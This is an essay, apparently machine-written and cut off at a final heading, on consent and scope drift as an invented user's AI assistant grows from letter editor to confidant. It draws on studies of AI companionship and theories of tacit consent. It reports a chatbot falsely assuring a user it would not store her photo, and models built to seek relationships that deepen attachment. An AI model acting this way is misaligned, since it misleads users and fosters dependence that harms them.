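# Consent and changes of scope in long-running relationships between people and AI assistants

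## What changes in a long relationship with an AI assistant, and what consent requires

AI assistants are programs that take instructions in ordinary language. They can write, search and plan, and they can act for people who give them access to their accounts. Many people start by using an assistant for something small. Over months, it may come to hold a record of their private life and send messages in their name, and they may tell it about their troubles before they tell anyone else. The most developed account of when one party needs another's permission, and what makes that permission valid, is the ethics of informed consent, which began in medicine and medical research. That account is hard to apply to assistants because what a person agreed to keeps changing after they agree.

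Denise, an invented user, loses her job as a warehouse planner in January and starts pasting application letters into an assistant to tidy the English. She accepts the terms of service without reading them. In February, tired of repeating her circumstances, she turns on the assistant's memory, which now stores details of her redundancy, her savings, her son's asthma and the fact that she cannot work nights. In April she connects her email, because recruiters write at all hours and she is slow to reply. She approves each draft for two weeks, then lets the assistant send replies on its own. By early summer it is also answering the school and the landlord. One night in June, after a bad interview, she types a few lines about a quarrel with her husband over money. The reply is kind and sensible, and she comes back the next night. In July she finds work and no longer needs the help she signed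 up for, but the memory, the email access and the nightly conversations continue. By August she talks to the assistant about her marriage every night and has not told her sister any of it.

Denise agreed to several things over time, but never to an assistant that both reads her husband's emails in the afternoon and advises her about him at midnight.

### Four dimensions of scope

The scope of an assistant has four dimensions: the tasks it does for a person, the information it holds about them, its authority to act on their behalf, and its emotional role in their life. Any one of these can change without the others. If Denise asks for meal plans as well as letters, the assistant's tasks expand but little else changes. When it went from drafting replies to sending them, only its authority changed. Turning on memory changed the information it held. Denise was writing the same letters, but the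 assistant could now use what she had said while working on one letter to help with all the others.

An assistant can also learn more about a person through inference, with no change of settings. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that suggests a run and learns something about the person's physical state from their refusal. They add that as an assistant's memory fills up, the stored data becomes less closely tied to the purpose for which the person supplied it.

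The emotional role is the hardest of the four to notice because no permission screen corresponds to it. Denise could describe a bad interview in February as background for the next letter, then describe the same interview in June because she wants comfort. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, describe a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to confide in it, expecting, perhaps wrongly, that it can handle this. They think general-purpose assistants are prone to this blurring of roles because the same software may be both tutor and confidant within an hour, and the two roles call for different norms.

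In practice the dimensions affect one another. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that a single exchange with a chatbot raises only the familiar worries about data collection, while a recurring quasi-relationship leads people to disclose more intimate information, which the system can keep indefinitely and companies may be able to access. Part of their framework is contextual integrity, the theory that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which it is shared. On that theory, information has flowed improperly if what Denise told her assistant at midnight affects the email it sends to a recruiter at nine, even if the email reveals no secret. Her husband is affected too, because his messages pass through the assistant without his consent. Jenkins and colleagues raise this problem about bystanders in general.

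### Who asks, and who gains from the answer

Manzini and colleagues point out that a relationship with an assistant always involves a third party, the people or organisation behind the machine. This is true even when Denise talks to the assistant alone at midnight. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and can change its behaviour, its memory and its terms. Suppose the assistant, which Denise has come to trust, asks whether it should go on remembering what she says about her marriage. The provider decided whether the assistant would ask at all, which answers she could choose from, and what would happen if she ignored the question. If she says yes, she is giving permission to the provider. It would also be hard to hold the assistant itself to an agreement because, as Manzini and colleagues observe, it is out of reach of the ordinary sanctions, such as disappointment or a loss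 of trust, that people use on one another.

The provider may earn more from one answer than from the other. Advertising is the plainest example. When OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to users of its free tier and its paid Go tier, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted the company as saying it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Six months later, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ads chosen from the current topic and not from past chats or memories. The difference is large for someone with Denise's chat history, and under either description the provider decided whether past chats were used. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of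 $1 billion a year.

OpenAI says that advertisers do not see chats and that advertising does not influence answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports placement rules meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. These rules might well keep ads out of Denise's conversations at night, but any provider that depends on advertising or subscriptions would still have an interest in her coming back.

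Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, holds that the need for robust consent to a medical intervention grows when the intervention is riskier, has more impact, depends more on contested values or touches a more private area, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. An AI provider that writes the consent question and profits when the user agrees has this kind of conflict of interest, even if it words the question fairly.

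### The elements of informed consent

Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into five elements, though the labels vary a little. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) note in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that the fifth has gone by several names.

- Disclosure: the party seeking consent tells the person what they need to know. How much that is depends on the standard, which may be what professionals customarily say, what a reasonable person would want to hear, or what this particular person would.
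- Understanding: the person takes in what they have heard. Very long forms can defeat this, and volunteers in medical trials often believe that the trial aims at their own recovery when it aims at general knowledge.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision. A patient whose own doctor invites her into a study may agree because she fears that her care would suffer if she declined, and many ethicists would doubt that consent.
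- Capacity: the person is able to make this decision at this time. Someone may be fit to decide one matter and unfit to decide another, or fit in the morning and unfit at night.
- Authorisation: the person gives permission, which takes more than failing to object.

Faden and Beauchamp deny that the five elements together define informed consent. For example, a physician who already knows all about a procedure can consent to undergo it with no disclosure. They think people constantly confuse two meanings of "informed consent".

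In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. The person substantially understands what is proposed, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises someone to do it. The last condition matters because a patient can assent to a treatment plan without authorising it, by yielding to authority as a child submits to a punishment from the school principal. To authorise is to use one's own right or power to give another person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. The person has to know that they are doing this.

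In the other meaning, informed consent is effective consent, which satisfies the institution's rules. Consent can meet either definition without meeting the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long discussion, agrees to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent is not legally valid. As an example of the reverse, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did. They hold that the rules should be judged against the standard of autonomous authorisation, though they accept that cost, efficiency and the patient's welfare must also shape them.

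*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* disputes the separation of the two meanings, arguing that if legal consent is meant to reflect a genuine decision, a law that accepts consent without one relies on a fiction. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) replaces autonomous authorisation with fairness between the parties as the test of valid consent in clinical research. That would shift attention from Denise's state of mind to how the provider treated her.

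It is also debatable whether these requirements apply outside the clinic. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and Eyal notes that most commercial transactions carry no duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the customer has understood it. A patient can generally withdraw consent after signing, but a car seller cannot. An assistant that corrects commas clearly belongs with the commercial cases. One that holds Denise's medical and marital history, acts in her name and is her only confidant has taken on much of what makes medicine demanding, namely the private subject matter, the gap in knowledge and the dependence. It seems right for the standard of consent to rise with the assistant's scope.

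### The click on the terms of service

In January Denise clicked a button to agree. The click probably counts as effective consent, since it met the provider's rules. As autonomous authorisation, it looks weak from the start. *Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) summarises the standard argument, made by the legal scholar Daniel Solove: people do not read privacy policies; if they read them, they do not understand them; if they understand them, they often lack the background to choose well; and if they have the background, biases may still skew their choice.

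Even if Denise had read every line of the terms with a lawyer, she would have had no reason to expect the nightly use that began in June, because she was then using the assistant to fix her English. Manzini and colleagues say that accepting a general assistant's terms at first use may not cover all cases, because users can hardly foresee at that point what they will come to use it for. Reading the terms more carefully would have improved Denise's consent to the scope of use in January, but it would have done little for her consent to the wider scope in August.

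Chomanski and Lauwaert defend consent given by people who accept a privacy policy without reading it. Bioethicists recognise a right not to know, on the grounds that patients may refuse surgery and refusing information usually has less serious consequences. Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that skipping a privacy policy is less serious still, and that users have good reasons to skip it. By one estimate, now more than a decade old, the productive capacity lost if everyone read these policies would be worth over $780 billion. Strong enough reasons can override the right not to know, and the argument addresses only the objection that users are uninformed, not whether they are free or competent.

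The defence is persuasive for a letter editor. It weakens as the scope grows, because a person who waives information needs some idea of what kind of thing she is agreeing to, and Denise waived the details of a letter editor. A provider might reply that she broadly authorised whatever came later. Faden and Beauchamp do allow broad authorisations, even one that hands every treatment decision to the doctor, but only from someone who understands that she is transferring that authority and intends to. Eyal reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of such broad authorisations anyway.

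Her consent was clearer in her later decisions. When she connected her email in April, she knew what she was handing over, wanted to do it, and understood that messages would go out under her name. She thereby authorised the assistant to write to recruiters, but this did not clearly cover writing to her landlord. Jenkins and colleagues see a general fault here, which is that consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event, granted to one service for one stated purpose, while an agent's work continues across many steps and services. She never clicked anything to agree to the nightly talks, and whether continuing them could count as consent needs a separate argument.

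### Drift, requests and imposed changes

The email connection was a requested change. Denise named it, wanted it and can say when it happened, so the only doubt is whether she knew enough. An imposed change also has a date, but the provider decides on it, for example by rewriting the terms, altering the assistant's manner or, as OpenAI did in February 2026, putting ads under the conversation. Scope drift is a change that builds up in small steps without anyone naming it or deciding on it. The spread from recruiters to the school and the landlord was drift, and so was the move from one remark about money to a nightly habit. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) includes interviews in which users of AI companions describe telling them more and more over time, which suggests that Denise's case is plausible.

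A single relationship can contain all of these, and one can lead to another. Denise asked for memory in February to save typing, and that memory was part of why the June conversation felt like talking to someone who knew her. Drift is the awkward case for consent because there is no obvious moment to ask. It requires explicit renegotiation, in which someone names the change and lets the person accept, narrow or refuse it.

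An assistant can't ask for consent to every change, just as a clinician doesn't owe a patient a long explanation before a routine blood draw. Jenkins and colleagues expect that if assistants asked at every decision, people would learn to click the requests away, as they did with cookie banners. They leave open which changes should require asking. Even when people consider each request, asking can make them less likely to complete a task. In one of the studies in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), on assistants that rely on a user's past, task completion fell about as much when the assistant sought consent as when it put up hard resistance. The paper recommends asking only when the stakes of a decision justify it.

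Faden and Beauchamp offer a test for comparing sets of consent rules, which we can use to judge whether asking helps. Other things being equal, the better set produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer empty ones. Asking Denise in August about her marriage and the assistant's memory could do well or badly by that test, since she might stop and make a decision, or she might tap yes at midnight to get back to the conversation.

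## How the relationship widens without a decision

An assistant can do more for someone who explains her circumstances. Each thing Denise disclosed helped her immediately, because the assistant wrote a better letter or she could make a shorter request. By June the assistant had enough background to answer a few lines about a quarrel without asking her to explain anything. The nightly conversation then became a habit, and a habit like this can turn into attachment, meaning that she would be sad to lose it.

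She made decisions about a letter, a setting and a bad evening, but never about the relationship itself, much as some couples come to share a home without ever deciding to. The assistant's authority to act also grew when she stopped approving drafts one by one, but the relationship's emotional and informational scope grew without even that much of a choice.

Social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how people become close, describes the same loop between any two people. They grow closer by telling each other personal things, and the closer they are, the more they tell. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to chatbots and adds that users often tell them things they would not tell another human. In one of its studies, 110 people who already had an AI companion talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot built by the researchers.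 At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week the two impressions began to converge. A few short conversations with a generic program were enough for the habit of treating software as company to carry over, though these people already had practice in it, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

### Starting by accident

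Many first-hand accounts of how such relationships begin come from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI partners. For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues collected 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts, written between December 2024 and August 2025. They grouped the posts by theme, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify each one in nineteen ways, including how the relationship started. When they repeated the classification with a second model, the two models' results agreed only moderately.

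Members said how the relationship started in only 16.7% of the posts. They described an accidental start in 10.2% of all posts and an intentional one in 6.5%, so about three in five of the stated origins were accidental. Most of the accidental relationships (6.6% of all posts) began with productivity tasks, and most of the rest began with entertainment or curiosity. Only 2.3% of posts described someone who had gone looking for a relationship with an AI. This is consistent with the products members mentioned, which were ChatGPT in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6%, and Replika, an app sold for companionship, in 1.6%.

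A forum like this cannot show how often practical use turns into attachment, because people who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and felt nothing have no reason to join. It is also a poor guide to how these relationships usually turn out, because the sample contains only popular posts and the forum exists to support its members. People whose relationships went badly may have left, though many who stayed write about grief after a model update. The percentages count posts, and one member may have written several.

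The origin stories call for some caution, because people who expect ridicule have a motive to remember their relationships as accidental. Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that members stress how organically their relationships grew, and that this helps them appear as rational people who came upon love without seeking a substitute for it. The posts are good evidence that people do move from problem-solving to romance, but they don't reliably show how many do.

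A representative sample gives a better estimate of how common emotional use is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before running a trial with them. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Far more of this use involved general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT than products designed for companionship. Denise's choice of confidant is therefore ordinary, although we cannot tell from the survey how many people came to it the way she did.

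### How disclosure deepens

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seventeen adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Only one had set out to date an AI. A woman who first asked ChatGPT for workout advice went on to talk to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually ordered wedding rings that it had picked. Another woman had gone to ChatGPT for legal research and said that it started sharing emotional things with her.

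All seventeen participants said their privacy boundaries loosened as they grew closer to the AI, including the nine who were generally cautious about personal details. This happened partly through reciprocal disclosure, in which one side shares something personal and the other is encouraged to do the same. One man said his early conversations were mostly about the chatbot's own mind, and that he then told it his first name, age and country. Such an exchange between two people exposes both of them, but here only the man had given away any facts, since the chatbot risked nothing by talking about its mind.

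A woman in the same study wanted to send her AI partner a photo but worried about privacy. She sent it after the chatbot told her that it would not store the picture. The provider decides what to store, so the chatbot could not guarantee this. By contrast, one man stopped sending photos of his face after his chatbot told him not to.

Memory also helps widen the relationship. For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen people with experience of companion apps. Several said that being remembered from one conversation to the next made the relationship feel real, and four shared more than they had meant to. At least two worried more about the company losing their data than about it holding too much, because they saw the chat history as the relationship itself. Participants tended to trust the companion but doubt the company, so many gave false names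 or withheld photos and identity numbers.

That defence works for someone who starts with a companion app. Denise can hardly use it, because a job application needs her real name, address and work history. She had fully identified herself by the end of January, months before she said anything she might have preferred to say anonymously. However, Chiu and Foote's interviewees were often more guarded with general-purpose assistants than with companions. One thought of ChatGPT as a very intelligent box to put information into. An assistant's businesslike manner may slow disclosure, at least for people who have a companion app to compare it with.

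Both sets of interviews rely on what people remember, and Ma and colleagues chose people because a relationship had formed. Transcripts don't depend on memory. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that reduces a person's autonomy. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations.

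The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many people could show either of the two most common behaviours on the list, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, without being overreliant. In conversations where users shared their private lives, they did so about seventeen times on average, as one story led to the next. Most people showed only a little of the listed behaviour, and five conversations contained 60.7% of all the turns that the researchers had marked. The data are less useful for studying slow change, since the median history covered only two or three hours among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates.

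### Information that outlasts its setting

Looser boundaries matter more because what people say doesn't always stay in the setting where they said it. Under contextual integrity, the norm-based theory of privacy that Register and colleagues use, whether sharing information violates privacy depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and which rule governs sending it in that setting. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks the rule of medical confidentiality and so violates the patient's privacy. The doctor could say the same words to a nurse on the same ward without breaking that rule.

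The question about the rule is the hard one for Denise because her letter editor is now also her confidant. People know roughly what a friend may do with a confidence and what a secretary may do with a file, but no settled custom covers an assistant that acts as both. Register and colleagues note that AI agents can bring new senders and receivers into a setting, and may even change the shape of the setting itself.

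Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed the theory of contextual integrity, proposes assessing a new flow of information by identifying the norm it breaks, then asking how the breach affects the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. Some of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed already had such norms for their chatbots. One man was content for an AI to recall what he had told it, but would have found it creepy if it had looked up where he lived without being asked.

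### The model's character can drift too

A long emotional conversation can also change how the model behaves. Providers train assistants to keep to a default character, helpful and somewhat professional. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model keeps to that character using a direction in its internal activity. The lower the reading along this direction, the further the model has moved from its default character. The researchers took 15,000 user messages from multi-turn conversations and tested which kinds of message predicted the reading on the next turn.

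Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for refinement and practical how-to questions kept the model in character. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, or that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, moved it away from that character, as did some requests for creative writing in another voice.

If Denise's assistant behaves in the same way, editing letters kept it in the character she first met, and the conversations at night moved it away from that character, without she or the provider changing a setting. The finding is about changes from turn to turn within a conversation, so it does not imply that a model moves steadily further from its usual character over a summer. A model that has left its assistant character is not necessarily a worse listener. But the provider has presumably done most of its testing on the usual character, and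 users in distress are among the most likely to meet a different one.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

None of the evidence so far can separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who seeks one out. The trial by Kirk and colleagues can, because they randomly assigned people to different versions of a model. The 2,028 adults in the trial signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025.

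The researchers altered the model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, an adjustment to its internal activity, which they used at five settings. Higher settings made the model seek a relationship by joking, claiming feelings and lived experience, and revealing more about itself over time, while lower settings made it cold and formal. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of that person's earlier conversations or started afresh each day. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

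In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. People did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful at any stage.

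Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This distress was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by roughly 2 points a week over the trial, and a little faster with the warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a steady growth in attachment. Over the same month, people's sense that the AI understood them declined, fastest with the warmer models.

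People who talked about emotional matters relied on the AI more than people who talked about policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. They were also more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and that gap grew from 4 points to 9. These results are the closest thing to experimental evidence that disclosure and closeness reinforce each other.

Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, though by less as the weeks passed, and had no detectable effect on emotional or social health by the end of the month. People who had discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. The emotional group was no worse off than people in the single-session trial, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather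 than suffered harm. This last comparison is less reliable than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, although they noticed it. They rated a model with memory at 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, against 33 for one without. This is hard to reconcile with what Chiu and Foote's interviewees said about being remembered. People may mistake warmth for memory, since relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even to people whose model remembered nothing. A month of short chats may also be too little for memory to matter much. Memory did move people slightly towards seeing the AI as a friend, by 3 points on a scale from tool to friend. Given these results, memory may have done less to draw Denise back each night than she thinks, but it greatly increased the amount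 of information the provider holds about her.

The trial used a fairly small model that was already old by 2026 standards. Its most extreme settings were unlike anything on sale, but its moderate ones resembled real products. Attachment peaked halfway between neutral and the warmest setting, and people were somewhat put off by warmer settings than that. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The median 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from neutral to the warmest setting. By that measure, ordinary assistants were already between neutral and the setting where attachment peaked.

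### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues used separation distress as a proxy for wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was as a proxy for liking. They sorted participants by how both changed over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and the remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less.

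Exposure made that last pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues expect that for every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model, one more would show the pattern than if the same people had discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding model.

This bears on what a provider can infer from the fact that Denise keeps coming back. Her return is evidence that she approves of the nightly conversations only to the extent that she would be less likely to return if she did not approve. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

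P(returns | approves) / P(returns | does not approve)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each night 90% of users who approve return, and 30% of users who don't approve also return. Approving users are then three times as likely to return, so a return is some evidence of approval. If wanting without liking raises the second figure to 75%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and a return is almost no evidence of approval. The provider's usage figures would look better in the second case because more people returned.

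Falling enjoyment does not necessarily mean disapproval. People choose to keep old friends even though new ones are more exciting, and Kirk and colleagues accept that attachment in good human relationships often deepens as novelty fades. They think their own result differs because participants also came to feel less understood and their health did not improve. That is a reasonable case for the average participant, but it cannot show whether any particular person in the 23% had made a mistake.

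The measure of wanting is also weak, because it rests on a single question about sadness, and people may be sad to lose something they have good reason to value. But other results suggest the same thing. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

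### A chatbot that lost to word games

Kirk and colleagues paid their participants to turn up, so the trial could not show who would have come back unpaid. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied what participants did after the payments stopped. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing. Of the chatbot users, 22% had kept chatting, and fewer than half of those were still chatting when surveyed. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

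This is hard to reconcile with the view that companion chatbots hook everyone who tries them. People also don't always disclose more over time. Guingrich and Graziano describe a three-week study by Croes and Antheunis (2021) in which people told an older chatbot, Mitsuku, less about themselves as the weeks passed.

The trial is less reassuring about cases like Denise's. Guingrich and Graziano sensibly asked the chatbot users not to disclose sensitive or identifying details, but this removed much of what deepens these relationships. The participants had not chosen Replika, and it did no work for them. The trial also compared the chatbot with a popular daily puzzle, which is a demanding comparison because a new puzzle appears every morning. Averages can also hide effects on a minority. People who began the study with a stronger wish for company attributed more humanlike qualities to the chatbot,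 and people who attributed more of these qualities to it reported that it had more influence, mostly for the better, on their dealings with family and friends. Denise also wanted company on the night in June when she first wrote about the quarrel.

Denise also had a reason to open the assistant the next day, even if she hadn't enjoyed the conversation, because it was answering the school and the landlord for her. The participants who tired of Replika could stop using it, but Denise would have had to take back her own correspondence. As long as she left that with the assistant, she could resume the conversation about her marriage with a single message.

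## Whether carrying on, or saying yes, counts as consent

A provider defending what happened with Denise could point out that she was always free to stop. She opened the conversation herself every night, using a memory that she had switched on. On this view she gave tacit consent, meaning consent that others infer from her silence or from her carrying on. The argument has four premises:

- Denise knew what the assistant was doing for her.
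- She could have stopped it whenever she liked.
- She carried on.
- Anyone who knowingly carries on with an arrangement that she is free to leave consents to it.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke used a similar argument to try to show that people who had never sworn allegiance to a government could still owe it obedience. He held that anyone who owned land in a country, lodged there or even travelled on its roads had tacitly consented to its rule. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) argues that Locke stretched the idea of consent too far, because a traveller on a road usually does not intend to agree to anything.

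Simmons does think that tacit consent is real and fairly common. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and by saying nothing they agree as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Silence counts as consent, on his account, only under five conditions:

- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
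- She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
- She can tell when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not cost her dearly.

In Simmons's example, the board members' silence would not count as consent if the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm, or if tradition let members dissent only by doing a back handspring. Their silence would still count if they were only nervous about the chairman or afraid he might not give them a lift to the station.

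### Did Denise know that anyone was asking?

Denise knew most of the facts, including that the assistant remembered things and what she had typed the night before. But nobody had proposed that it become her confidant, so she was not answering a proposal when she came back on the second night in June. She also had no deadline for objecting, after which her silence could have meant yes.

Suppose that in May, before extending the email arrangement, the assistant had told Denise that the school was now writing to her, and that the assistant would answer routine messages from Monday unless she objected. If she had read this on Thursday, understood it and did not object before Monday, she would have consented as the board members did. Tacit consent can therefore work between a person and an assistant, but someone has to ask the question first.

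The provider's case is better than Locke's on the freedom to leave. David Hume objected to Locke in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by failing to jump into the sea. Denise can close her laptop, which ends the night's conversation but does not delete what the provider has stored. Leaving altogether would mean taking back her correspondence and perhaps missing the assistant's company. These losses are worse than missing a lift to the station, but they are probably not severe enough to violate Simmons's condition, which rules out only extremely detrimental consequences. The argument from continued use fails mainly because Denise did not know that her conduct would count as an answer, and it would fail even if she could leave without losing anything.

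*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) defends a more modest reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, and evidence can overturn it. A provider could reasonably presume that someone who keeps asking for help with letters agrees to receive it. The presumption is much weaker for the nightly conversations, because people may return to a companion they no longer enjoy. Denise could rebut it by truthfully saying that she never considered the matter.

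Simmons also explains why continued use looks so much like consent. Some acts, he says, "imply" consent without being consent. An act may show that someone would have agreed if asked, as Denise's return each night may well do. But a neighbour who would gladly have lent her car still has grounds for complaint if someone takes it without asking. Other acts bind a person as though she had agreed. For example, fairness requires someone who joins a baseball game to accept the umpire's decisions. Denise's use of the assistant may likewise oblige her to pay her subscription, but it is hard to see how fairness could give the provider a right to reuse what she said about her husband. She is glad of the conversations, but that approval is an attitude rather than the act that consent requires.

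### Whether "help me with my life" covers a quarrel

Denise agreed to some things, so it matters what her agreement covered. Suppose that when she turned on the assistant's memory in February, she typed "just help me with my life". In June she mentioned a quarrel, and the assistant remembered it.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that valid consent requires a person to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to consent to. For the last, both parties must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. This standard is low, but what Denise said in February may still not meet it when it comes to her marriage, which had not come up.

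Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks which actions a given act of consent permits. One answer is that it permits only what the consent-giver intends to permit. Another is that the consent-giver must also successfully communicate that intention to the other person. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates Dougherty's objection to both answers with an invitation to a summer house. The host says "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the guest owns a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The host never intended to admit a Labrador, yet the guest may surely bring it, because the public meaning of the invitation takes priority over the host's private intention.

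Dougherty therefore ties the scope of consent to evidence. As Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the principle, an action falls within someone's consent at a given time if and only if:

- she has given consent and has not withdrawn it;
- the reliable evidence already available sufficiently supports the reading that she intends her consent to apply to that action;
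- the evidence that the other party would have after making the checks it ought to make also supports that reading.

How much the other party should check with her depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. The assistant does not need to check before correcting a spelling mistake. Keeping a record of someone's marriage is more serious, and asking about it would take only one line. By Dougherty's principle, Denise's February sentence does not clearly cover keeping a record of the quarrel, so the assistant should ask.

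Ichikawa objects that the duty to check is separate from consent. In his example, someone asks to use his yard, and a passing train drowns out his yes. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, though the other person should still check before inviting friends over. On Dougherty's principle, his consent doesn't cover the gathering until there is better evidence that he agreed, and it could then cover it without his doing anything more. Ichikawa adds that, under the principle, a foreign-trained surgeon in a xenophobic town would have to ask each patient about foreign degrees or else commit assault. This is a serious problem for the principle, but it matters less in Denise's case, because both philosophers would tell the provider to ask when the evidence leaves her wishes unclear. They would disagree only if she had privately meant to include her marriage. Ichikawa would then say that the provider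 had her consent but was careless, while Dougherty would say that it had no consent. If she hadn't thought about her marriage, it is hard to find consent on either view.

Woodard makes the more practical objection that applying the principle requires weighing conventions, context, personality and past dealings, which the parties to a dispute will probably weigh differently. An assistant with months of chat history has an unusual amount of this evidence. But searching what Denise told it in confidence to work out whether she would mind its using that information is already a use of it.

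### Which norm did she set aside?

In a shorter work also called *The Scope of Consent*, Neil Manson (2018) narrows the question by describing consent as a limited exception to a right that otherwise stays in place. Someone who lends her car has not lent her other belongings, and a patient who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her leg. Broad consent can still have limits. People who give samples to a biobank, a store of human tissue and data for research, can permit studies that nobody has yet designed, but this does not let the police use their data. Consent can also expire. If someone says yes to a kiss and the other person leaves the room and returns twenty years later, few people would think the yes still holds.

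In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver, by which a person sets aside particular obligations, prohibitions or rights in "controlled and specific ways". They argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. This view is useful for AI assistants because nobody can describe every future use in advance, but we can ask which protections the person has waived.

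When Denise typed the lines about the quarrel, she plainly allowed the assistant to read and answer them. She probably also allowed it to recall them the next night, since she had switched on the memory to avoid repeating herself. She did nothing to set aside the expectation that something confided about a marriage will not influence a letter to a recruiter or help an advertiser reach her. She could not have waived her husband's claims over his own emails because, as Manson observes, a person can usually make exceptions only to the duties that others owe to her.

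Manson puts some of the burden on the person giving consent. If a patient has a horror of Scottish medical equipment and could easily say so, but keeps quiet, many theorists would say that the doctor does not wrong her by using a Scottish syringe. People rely on a shared background, so they should speak up when they want something unusual. Doctors and patients have such a background, but users and providers hardly have one for an assistant that is both letter editor and confidant. It is therefore fairer to expect the provider, which knows how the memory works, to explain what is normal than to expect Denise to have mentioned her limits.

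### Friends do not ask

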